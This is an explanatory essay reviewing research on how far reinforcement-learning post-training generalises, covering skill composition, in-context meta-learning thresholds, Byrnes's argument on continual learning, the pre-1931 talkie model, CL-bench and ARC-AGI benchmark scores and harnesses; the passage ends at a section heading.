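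The shape of a problem matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than before and find solutions with new shapes. They learned balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and stayed weak at those with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

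### Whole tasks teach more than their parts

To study what a developer should have a model practise, He and colleagues trained two groups of models on tasks involving data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One group practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while the other practised whole sequences and had to give the final result.

Training on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no improvement on sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On these tasks, the models were almost perfect at the separate operations, but as the tasks got larger, models trained only on single operations soon had a success rate near zero on the whole task. A small trial with software tools, where one request required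 several function calls, showed the same pattern.

Earlier results in mathematics are consistent with this. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on individual skills after RL, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that required combining two of those skills.

Part of the reason is that errors add up. He and colleagues prove the following limit:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps

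C is at least the number of steps, and it is higher if situations that arise midway through a task are rarer in single-step practice than in real tasks. For 20 steps with a 1 per cent error rate, the upper limit is 20 per cent if those situations are equally common in both, and 60 per cent if some are three times rarer in practice. These are worst cases, and a model may do much better.

A developer therefore can't just build a thousand cheap exercises, one per skill, and expect the model to be able to combine the skills. Some of the training has to use whole tasks, which usually cost more to build and grade.

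### Whether RL can supply a missing method

Two studies from 2026 are less optimistic than Yuan and colleagues about what RL adds. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught a small model an invented arithmetic in which symbols stood for numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before RL, they taught some copies of the model to reason forwards, some backwards, and some to use either method at random.

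After RL on longer problems, the copies that knew both methods got at least 95 per cent right, because they had learned which method suited which problem. Those that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. *OMEGA* also found accuracy near zero in most cases where a problem needed a new strategy.

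In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs that turn one coloured grid into another, using 119 basic operations. RL on models that had seen only single-operation examples produced no combinations. When models saw 250 suitable two-operation examples before RL, they solved 33.6 per cent of two-operation tasks in at least one of 64 attempts. RL then helped them solve more of these tasks, but it didn't help with tasks of three or four operations, which seemed to need their own examples.

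These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL on pairs improves longer chains. The results may differ because RL reinforces successes and so needs some to start with. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5 per cent of triples before RL, while Ma and Anand's models almost never combined two operations unless they had seen suitable examples.

The tasks also differ in how much the model is told. Yuan and colleagues' problems name the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's models are given grids before and after a change and must work out which operations to combine. Real work is usually more like the second case, since a client describes a problem without listing the skills needed to solve it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Countdown also requires the model to search for a combination,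 and RL training still carried over to larger problems there.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial ones. The initial training of a frontier model covers many more methods, so RL has more to select from.

### What the developers are betting on

Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of varied RL environments, will produce general problem-solving skills. One such skill would be making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. In the strongest version of the bet, a model trained this way could have advised Lyndon Johnson on his 1948 Senate race with better judgment than his own, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002. Patel considers it an open question whether even a trillion dollars' worth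 of environments would achieve this.

The best controlled evidence for transfer between different kinds of task again comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested whether practice with strings would help models with Countdown. None of the models had any RL on Countdown.

| Learned basic Countdown skills | RL practice on strings | Score on Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |
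| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

Training on combining string functions doubled the score on an arithmetic game, but only for a model that already had the game's basic skills. When the game used four numbers, the best model scored only about 6 per cent. If this pattern holds more widely, RL in one field can help a model use the skills it already has in another, but can't replace those skills.

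Yuan and colleagues also mention two other cross-domain studies. In Logic-RL, models got better at mathematics after practising logic puzzles. In Guru, practice in other domains helped models more when the test domain was common in their initial training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the initial training had already taught the basic skills for those domains. If so, fields that appear less often in text would benefit least, and developers also have the least data for them.

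Other evidence suggests that transfer is narrower. The models tested by He and colleagues improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a data-structure problem. Forethought mentions a more extreme case, in which a network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, although the same learning algorithm can master both games if it trains on each.

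Forethought wrote in September 2026 that generalisation from RL "still seems to be fairly limited". If that continues, a company hoping to automate AI research may have to collect data for most parts of the work, by recording researchers' screens or building environments for each part. Forethought gives no measurement to support this overall judgement, but the essay is otherwise optimistic about rapid AI progress.

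Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then uses it on long ones. A context is the material a model can consider at once. Patel also infers from this remark that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, and asks how a model trained on office tasks could then build a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining why performance drops on long inputs, which could happen even if problem-solving skills carried over well. The experiments with chains of functions are better evidence that length is a problem.

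### Whether better environments would bring a jump

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against the prediction that good RL environments would make models improve much faster than the existing trend. Some people made this prediction in 2025 because they thought companies had so far scaled up RL with poor environments. But companies had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend probably already included much of the benefit. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look dramatic to the people working on them, and progress would slow down without new ones.

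One objection is that companies had only just started to take quality seriously. Redwood Research replies that the extra effort would displace other work that was nearly as useful. Another objection is that models will soon build good environments for themselves. Redwood Research replies that models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone, so the effect should come gradually. A third is that companies waste much of their computing on badly run training. Redwood Research estimates that fixing this would be worth at most a fourfold increase in computing, or about half a year of progress.

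The essay doesn't rule out a jump. It counts perhaps two breakthroughs that clearly broke the trend in about 20 years, or roughly one a decade. The weak point is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from better environments. The sharp rise in the Remote Labor Index in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because Redwood Research was mainly predicting the pace of progress in software engineering, and one test can rise quickly while the wider trend stays steady.

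The argument is also compatible with a lot of transfer. If practice in one field helps in ten others, the trend already included that help.

### Telling transfer from leakage

Suppose a company trains a model in a thousand RL environments, none of them about law, and the model gets better at legal work. General skills may have carried over, but the model may also have practised on contracts in an insurance environment or seen the test questions in its initial training text. A higher score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

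One way to rule out earlier exposure is to invent the material. The model could not have seen Yuan and colleagues' "func_16" before the experiment, so it must have learned the function there. Excluding a whole group of functions from training on combinations is also stricter than excluding individual questions, because the model can't succeed by remembering similar combinations. Tests made from new material apply the same idea to models that have already been trained.

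In the Countdown experiment, a comparison model that practised only single string functions gained about 3 percentage points, while the model that also practised pairs gained 18. A general benefit from more RL can't easily explain that difference.

Researchers also have to remove training examples that have shortcuts. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom looks like a combination of two operations, but a single half-turn gives the same result. Ma and Anand compared each program with tens of thousands of simpler ones and discarded it if any of them was equivalent. They also chose the example grids so that no simpler program would fit them. When they let more of the examples have shortcuts while keeping the total at 100, success on two-operation tasks fell from 14.7 to 3.6 per cent. A developer who counts such examples as practice in combining skills would overestimate how much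 the training covers.

Another way to test whether RL taught a model something new is to give the model from before RL many more attempts. If it eventually finds the same answers, RL may only have made them more likely. On chains of five functions, Yuan and colleagues' RL model led the earlier model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024, which suggests that it had learned something new. In Ma and Anand's experiment, the advantage from RL disappeared at 256 attempts.

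For a commercial model, a developer could train two versions that differ only in whether they practise one field, such as law. Then:

share carried over = (score without legal practice − score before RL) / (score with legal practice − score before RL)

Suppose the score was 20 per cent before RL, 44 per cent after RL without legal practice, and 60 per cent after RL with it. Then 24 of the 40 points gained, or three-fifths, came without legal practice. The developer would also have to search the other environments for legal material, and repeat the test in several fields because law may be unusual.

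Even this would measure only what carries over during RL. Legal language appears throughout the text used for initial training, including news stories, novels and terms of service. A developer could hardly remove it all without producing a very different model.

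## Can training on enough tasks produce a fast learner?

Meta-learning might let a model that needed millions of examples in training learn a new task from a handful in a session. If this worked well enough, wide training coverage would have produced an efficient learner, and the dispute over coverage and efficiency would mostly disappear.

Such a model could even do well on Chollet's measure, provided we treat the trained model as the starting system. Its priors would then include a general method of learning but not the answer to the new task, and its only experience would be the few examples in the session.

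### How slow training can teach fast learning

Meta-learning runs at two speeds, which a simple regression problem makes visible. Let each task be a hidden slope w. An example of the task is a pair of numbers, x and y, where y is w × x plus a little random noise. Training then goes like this:

1. Pick a slope at random.
2. Generate a sequence of examples from it.
3. Have the model predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs in the sequence.
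4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.
5. Start again with another slope.

The slope changes with every sequence, so storing the latest one in the weights wouldn't help with the next. The error keeps falling only if the weights come to encode a method for working out a slope from examples. The developer can then freeze the weights, and the model will apply the method to slopes that weren't in its training data.

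However, if training uses only a few slopes, the weights can store them all, and the model only has to identify which one fits the examples. Suppose the training slopes were −1 and 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The model is then given two examples from a task with a slope of 1.5: x = 1 with y = 1.5, and x = 2 with y = 3.

A model that recalls its training tasks averages the stored slopes, giving each a weight that depends on how badly it misses the examples:

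weight of a stored slope ∝ exp( −sum of squared errors / (2 × 0.25) )

The slope 0.5 misses the two examples by 1 and 2, which gives it a relative weight of e^−10, while the slope −1 misses them by 2.5 and 5, which gives it e^−62.5. Nearly all the weight goes to 0.5, so at x = 3 the model predicts 1.5 when the right answer is 4.5. Further examples shift even more weight to this wrong slope.

A model that has learned to estimate slopes does something closer to ridge regression, which is ordinary line-fitting with a slight pull towards zero:

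estimated slope = sum of xy / (sum of x² + 0.25) = 7.5 / 5.25 ≈ 1.43

It predicts 4.29 at x = 3, and more examples bring its prediction closer to 4.5. Both models would do well on the two training slopes, so only testing them on a new slope shows which can learn.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training tasks a model needs before it learns new tasks instead of recalling old ones. They used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and a version of the problem with eight inputs, so each task consisted of eight hidden numbers. Each sequence held up to 16 examples. They varied the number of tasks in the training pool but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million, then tested the models on tasks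 from outside the pool.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved almost exactly like a perfect recaller and failed on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its behaviour moved closer to ridge regression, the best possible method for this problem. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on new tasks far from any it had trained on.

Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training the models on more sequences from the same pool of tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training encouraged recall, as one would expect. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and extra training then brought the model closer to ridge regression. At 32,768 tasks, each task still appeared in about 3,900 sequences, and a model that recalled the tasks perfectly would have had a lower training error. The transformer could solve new tasks because it didn't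 fully minimise its training error.

The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks got more complicated. To see how slowly, compare it with the number of tasks in a coarse grid that tries just three values for each hidden number:

| Hidden numbers per task | Tasks in the grid | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,561 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 43 million | 33,000 |
| 32 | 1.9 million billion | 66,000 |

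This result is encouraging for coverage. If real work behaved the same way, a developer could train a model on a modest sample of tasks and it would handle the others with almost no extra training. The transformer needed about two billion examples to learn a method that can be written in one line, but afterwards it learned each new task as efficiently as is mathematically possible.

### How far the threshold result reaches

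The new tasks in that experiment were the same kind of problem with new numbers, drawn from the same bell curve. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, made the test harder by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on directions within some angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on directions outside that angle.

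Once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, the models did equally well in all directions, including nearly opposite ones. With noisy examples, they needed about 135 degrees. These angles cover more of the space than they appear to. In ten dimensions, directions within 120 degrees make up about 94 per cent of the total, and those within 135 degrees make up more than 99 per cent. The models therefore generalised fully only when training covered nearly all directions.

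Models generalised partially even when their training covered a much narrower range. Those trained within 45 degrees, less than 1 per cent of all directions, already did better on almost opposite directions than a method limited to the directions in its training region. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks, and found that models trained on few tasks only recalled those tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could learn new tasks within that region, but learning tasks outside it required many tasks from a wide region.

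Model size also affects the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, presumably because it had less room to store them. Widening the larger transformer didn't raise its threshold further. Frontier models have far more room than either transformer, and nobody has worked out how to count the tasks in a collection of ordinary text, so the threshold for language is unknown.

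A theory from October 2026 adds another worry, which is that fast learning may not last. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied artificial documents. Each document has a topic, which is just a list of how often each word occurs, and the model has to predict the next word. It can do so by recognising one of the training topics or by counting the words so far, which also works for a new topic. With D topics, K different words and documents of T words, each method becomes available at roughly this number of training documents:

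counting words: K² / (2 × T × G)

recognising topics: D × K / T

G is how much the earlier words in a document help in predicting the next one. The number of topics, D, appears only in the formula for recognition. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, recognition becomes possible at around 128 documents. With 51,200 topics, it takes about 12,800, but counting becomes possible as early as before. So with enough topics, the model first learns to learn from context. As it trains on more documents from the same topics, it shifts to recognising those topics, and its predictions on new ones get worse. The small transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained went through both stages at about the predicted points.

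They conclude that a model inevitably loses in-context learning as data grows, unless something limits its size or training. The transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained may well have been such an exception, which would reconcile the theory with their finding that more practice helped above the threshold. Storing 32,768 tasks means storing 262,144 numbers, and two billion examples were ample for estimating those. A shortage of data therefore can't explain why the transformer didn't switch to recall, so the explanation must lie in the model or its training.

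If the theory carries over to real training, doubling the data without adding tasks pushes a model towards recall, while doubling both the data and the number of tasks leaves the balance unchanged. That would be another reason to want the 10,000 years of practice material that Mechanize called for.

### XLand and AdA

In 2021, DeepMind tried to produce fast learners with XLand, a system that generates simulated 3D worlds and games to play in them, such as hide and seek or bringing certain objects together. Its agents trained by reinforcement learning on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could then make progress in many games they had not trained on, sometimes by trying things until something worked.

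AdA, the 2023 successor, was aimed more directly at learning. The agent had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. Many tasks had hidden rules, such as which two objects would combine into a third, so the agent did best if it experimented at first and used the results later. DeepMind's training program kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. On new tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts about as fast as people did, and it adapted better when it had trained on a larger pool of tasks.

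That is a much richer case than regression, and it shows that RL can teach a network to experiment. But all the tasks came from one simulator, with the same physics and similar kinds of rules. AdA also had only a few short attempts in which to learn, so its success is little evidence about learning that takes weeks.

### Learning a rulebook within a session

Office work requires a different skill: reading unfamiliar material and acting on it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 sets of reference material that models were unlikely to know from training, such as the laws of a fictional country and the syntax of an invented programming language. Unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, CL-bench gives the model everything it needs in writing. A model solves one of the 1,899 tasks only if it meets every item on a checklist averaging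 about 17 items. Without the reference material, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so knowledge from training isn't enough.

In one task, a user wants a drone to carry hazardous goods in gusty wind and asks for a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the manual contains no such function, but its flight plan omitted the required airspace request and did not fill in which drone to send or where.

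The ten models tested at the launch in February 2026 solved 17.2 per cent of tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent, while GPT-5.2, though newer, solved 18.1 per cent. All the models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulation, solving about 12 per cent of such tasks on average.

Few later scores are available. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench Leaderboard* (2026) put Tencent's Hy3 first on 1 December with 23.8 per cent, but it has scores for only three models. None are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it can't show how much the strongest models have improved since February. The Tencent and Fudan University teams behind CL-bench have also made a companion test of 405 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, it replaces the tidy reference material with everyday messages and fragmented notes. These are closer to the local knowledge that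 Patel thinks most jobs depend on.

The low scores partly reflect the strict marking. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the individual checklist items but solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single item, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37 per cent. In three-quarters of these near misses, the model had broken a local rule, such as one about format or order. For instance, it might notice a gap in an event log but not report it with the exact label the manual requires.

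Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the rules in the material before answering, check its draft against the list and correct the draft. The lists covered 94 per cent of the rules on the hidden checklists, but the score rose only to 28.1 per cent. The model could evidently find nearly all the rules when told to, but it couldn't apply them reliably. Twelve other methods, including several for retrieving relevant passages, raised the score by less than a point or lowered it.

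So models can learn from a document they have never seen, but not dependably. The scores don't show how far models are behind people, because a person might also miss one item in 17. Most of the tasks build on familiar ideas. A fictional country's legal system still has courts, evidence and precedents, and an invented programming language probably has variables and loops. The hardest test for a fast learner would be material whose basic ideas are new.

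### Byrnes's argument from linear algebra

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that language models would fail in that case, however much material they were given. He uses "real continual learning" to mean a process that keeps changing the weights and lets new ideas build on earlier ones. His examples include the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that went from random moves to expert play by practising against itself.

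Byrnes first argued that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of a program that starts out bad at a video game and improves over a million rounds. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it keep playing. The original program would keep getting better, but Byrnes expects the transformer not to go beyond what it saw in training. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing could find and run the program's learning algorithm, but a transformer can find only the closest approximation that fits inside a transformer.

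In the discussion that followed, he extended the claim to all meta-learning, including RL. But he accepts that a model can imitate a small number of weight changes, and perhaps match what a person learns in a minute. The regression results are compatible with his view, since ridge regression is a short calculation.

In Byrnes's thought experiment, a developer filters linear algebra and everything that depends on it out of the training data, trains a large model on the rest, and gives it a pile of linear algebra textbooks to read in a session. Byrnes firmly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and a reader can't make sense of eigenvectors before understanding matrices. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can only build so many ideas on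 top of one another before it has to produce the next word. It then starts again with the same weights.

A person with the same books would take weeks or months, and her brain would change as she read. Byrnes says that sending her notes back in time to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to do the learning.

One commenter replied that written reasoning removes the limit on consecutive steps. When a model writes down a conclusion, the output of its last layer becomes input to its first, and it can continue from there. It could explain a matrix to itself in a form it can easily read, and the internal representations of that explanation would have much the same effect as changed weights. RL could select for models that write useful explanations, notice when they haven't understood something and look for a better explanation. The commenter agreed that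 today's models would fail the linear algebra test and that RL is an inefficient way to teach this.

Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more text for it to read, like the textbooks. The model has to make sense of both with the same fixed number of layers each time it produces a word, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to it within that limit.

Their disagreement is ultimately about how far understanding can be compressed into words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that understanding eigenvectors takes 300 consecutive steps and a model has 100 layers. If the model can write the result of the first 100 steps in a note that takes ten steps to read, it has 90 layers left for new steps and will finish in a few rounds. If reading the note takes as many steps as working it out did, the model never gets any further. Most mathematical writing falls in between. A good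 definition saves a reader a lot of work, but students still need exercises before they can use it.

Neither side had an experiment that settles this. Another commenter pointed to a study in which a transformer trained on another agent's learning history seemed to overtake that agent. Byrnes objected that the transformer had probably seen the agent's later, better play during training, so it could have copied a strategy without learning how to find one. The commenter conceded that he had misread the graph. As a fairer test, Byrnes suggested cutting off the training record before the agent masters the game, then seeing whether the transformer keeps improving past that point. AdA avoids this objection because it learned by RL instead of imitation, but it makes only a few attempts at each task, which is within what Byrnes already allows.

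CL-bench slightly supports his view, because the models were bad at inferring laws from data, and most solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks on unfamiliar mathematical systems. However, they could also have failed those tasks through carelessness, as they often did elsewhere.

Even if Byrnes is right, the limitation might matter little in practice. The first commenter argued that automating AI research may not require this kind of learning, since the field already has well-developed ideas and many improvements need few new ones. Byrnes himself thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. This is the coverage argument again, and it doesn't settle what happens when a job needs ideas that aren't in the training data. Byrnes's claim is also about models with frozen weights, so it doesn't rule out systems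 that update their weights to store what they learn in a session.

### A model with no text after 1930

The closest thing to his thought experiment is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026), so it should know about algebra and ciphers but not about digital computers.

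Researchers gave talkie and a series of other models trained on old text a standard test of short problems in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Each prompt included a few unrelated Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The researchers also trained "modern twins", models with the same design, on recent web pages, which include code.

The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus.

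Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since a reader of old books on ciphers would know that decoding reverses encoding. But a model that copied the encoder and changed one symbol at random could also find the answer by chance within 100 attempts. A better test would compare how often talkie makes the right change with how often it makes similar wrong ones.

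The modern models had already seen a great deal of code, so the comparison with them mostly measures how much coverage helps and provides little evidence about learning ability. A model trained on the modern web with all the code removed would be a fairer comparison. On more general tests, talkie understood language and worked with numbers about as well as its twin, but it had less knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

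Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor data. There was no digital publishing in 1930, so all the training text came from scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70 per cent. Some later text also got through the filter, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. No one has found similar signs of leaked computer code, but such leaks make any surprising success harder to interpret.

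Byrnes would predict talkie's failure to write longer programs, but we would expect any model of this size to fail too. A few sample functions are much less help than a textbook, and talkie had no RL training in long written reasoning, which Byrnes's critics are relying on. A larger model with a Python manual and time to reason would be a much better test. If it still managed only one-line programs, that would be real evidence for Byrnes.

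The supply of old text limits how large such a model can usefully be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If fast learning appears only at that scale, a model trained on historical text won't show it, and researchers would have to filter a subject out of modern data, as Byrnes imagined. Nobody has yet done that for linear algebra.

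### Having AI design a better learner

Heavily trained systems might also produce a fast learner indirectly, by inventing a more efficient learning algorithm. Forethought expects this to happen, while Patel doubts that such poor learners could manage it. But a designer doesn't need the ability it is designing. Evolution, for example, produced efficient learners through extremely slow trial and error. Designing learning algorithms also suits RL in one respect, because a program can train a small model with a proposed algorithm and count the examples it needs. But methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, and each large test can cost as much as a full training run. An AI system doing this research would then have few results to learn from, and would need to learn a lot from each.

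## How do heavily trained systems handle problems built to be new?

A problem can be new to a learner in several ways. A *new instance* is an unseen case of a task the learner has practised, such as an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier. A *new combination* brings together ideas it has seen only separately, such as a tax question that depends on maritime law. A *new concept* is an idea that appears nowhere in its training, as the digital computer was for talkie, a language model whose training text ends in 1930.

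High training coverage should be enough for new instances. In the experiments on combining skills, the small models handled some new combinations and failed at others. Byrnes predicts that language models will fail at new concepts.

Whether a problem is a new combination or a new instance depends on what the learner has trained on. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so test designers try to build problems that the data is unlikely to contain. But once a test is public, developers can train models on similar problems, which can turn a new combination into a new instance.

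### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper that defined intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules use only basic ideas about objects and geometry that everyone has, and each puzzle should combine them in a new way.

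ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format, but its puzzles often require several rules at once. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the third version.

In 2020, the winner of a public competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5 per cent by test-time training, or briefly training the model further on the examples in each puzzle. Making language models larger had helped little. Scores rose when models learned to reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

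ARC Prize doubts that reasoning explains all of this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so that most of the private test closely resembles something in training. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened to both versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it.

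Its evidence is a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that doesn't mention ARC or colours. Gemini nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. It had therefore almost certainly trained on some ARC material. But that material could have been the public puzzles and online discussion of them, so the colour names don't show whether anyone generated millions more puzzles.

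Suppose puzzles draw on 100 basic operations and each puzzle combines four of them. There are about 3.9 million possible combinations, so a developer who generates a million different ones covers about a quarter. But any three operations appear together in about 25 of the practice puzzles, so a puzzle with an unseen combination of four shares three of its operations with about 100 practice puzzles. This dense practice leaves the model much less to work out.

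### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

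ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones, because it had concluded that a private test can't measure generalisation if it resembles the public examples too closely.

It also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This rule is fairly lenient. Suppose two games each need a 200-line program, with 150 lines in common. One program for both would take 250 lines, which is more than half of 400, so the games would pass even though their solutions share three-quarters of their lines.

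The scoring compares a model with people who are playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games, sets out the official formula for one level:

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the upper-median number among the people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for missing the last level by finishing the first in very few actions.

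If people complete each of a game's five levels in 10 actions, a model that needs 10, 20 and 40 actions for the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 for those levels. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11 per cent. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model could therefore complete every level and still score only 4 per cent, if it used just under five times the human number of actions on each.

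Unlike Chollet's measure, the formula does not account for a model's prior training. If one model has trained on a million similar games and another has never seen a game, both get the same ARC-AGI-3 score for the same moves. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by training it on a wider range of games, provided they are close enough to the private ones.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games also needs qualifying, because it considered a game for the test even if only two of the ten people who tried the game completed every level.

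### From half a per cent to 62.7

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, measured against the second-best of ten players. By the April edition of its paper, ARC Prize had switched to the upper-median player as the baseline, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent.

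The later scores come from ARC Prize, including its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and from the commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*:

| Model | Score on the private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March, rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

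A second figure for Astra, 99.9 per cent, comes from the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write down and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer has built. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses.

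OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a public game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, still a very large gain for one generation.

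Astra has the same weights in both harnesses, so the 37 points between its best scores measure how much it loses when it has to rely on its own notes. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter. The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all the same way.

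With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected them to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

The comparison slightly favours Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish but no reason to use fewer moves. A model can also think without a time limit before acting, though this costs money. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game, compared with at most about $18 for a tester. Neither advantage can explain a rise from 0.5 per cent, because earlier models were compared with the same testers and could also think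 between moves.

### Better learning or better coverage?

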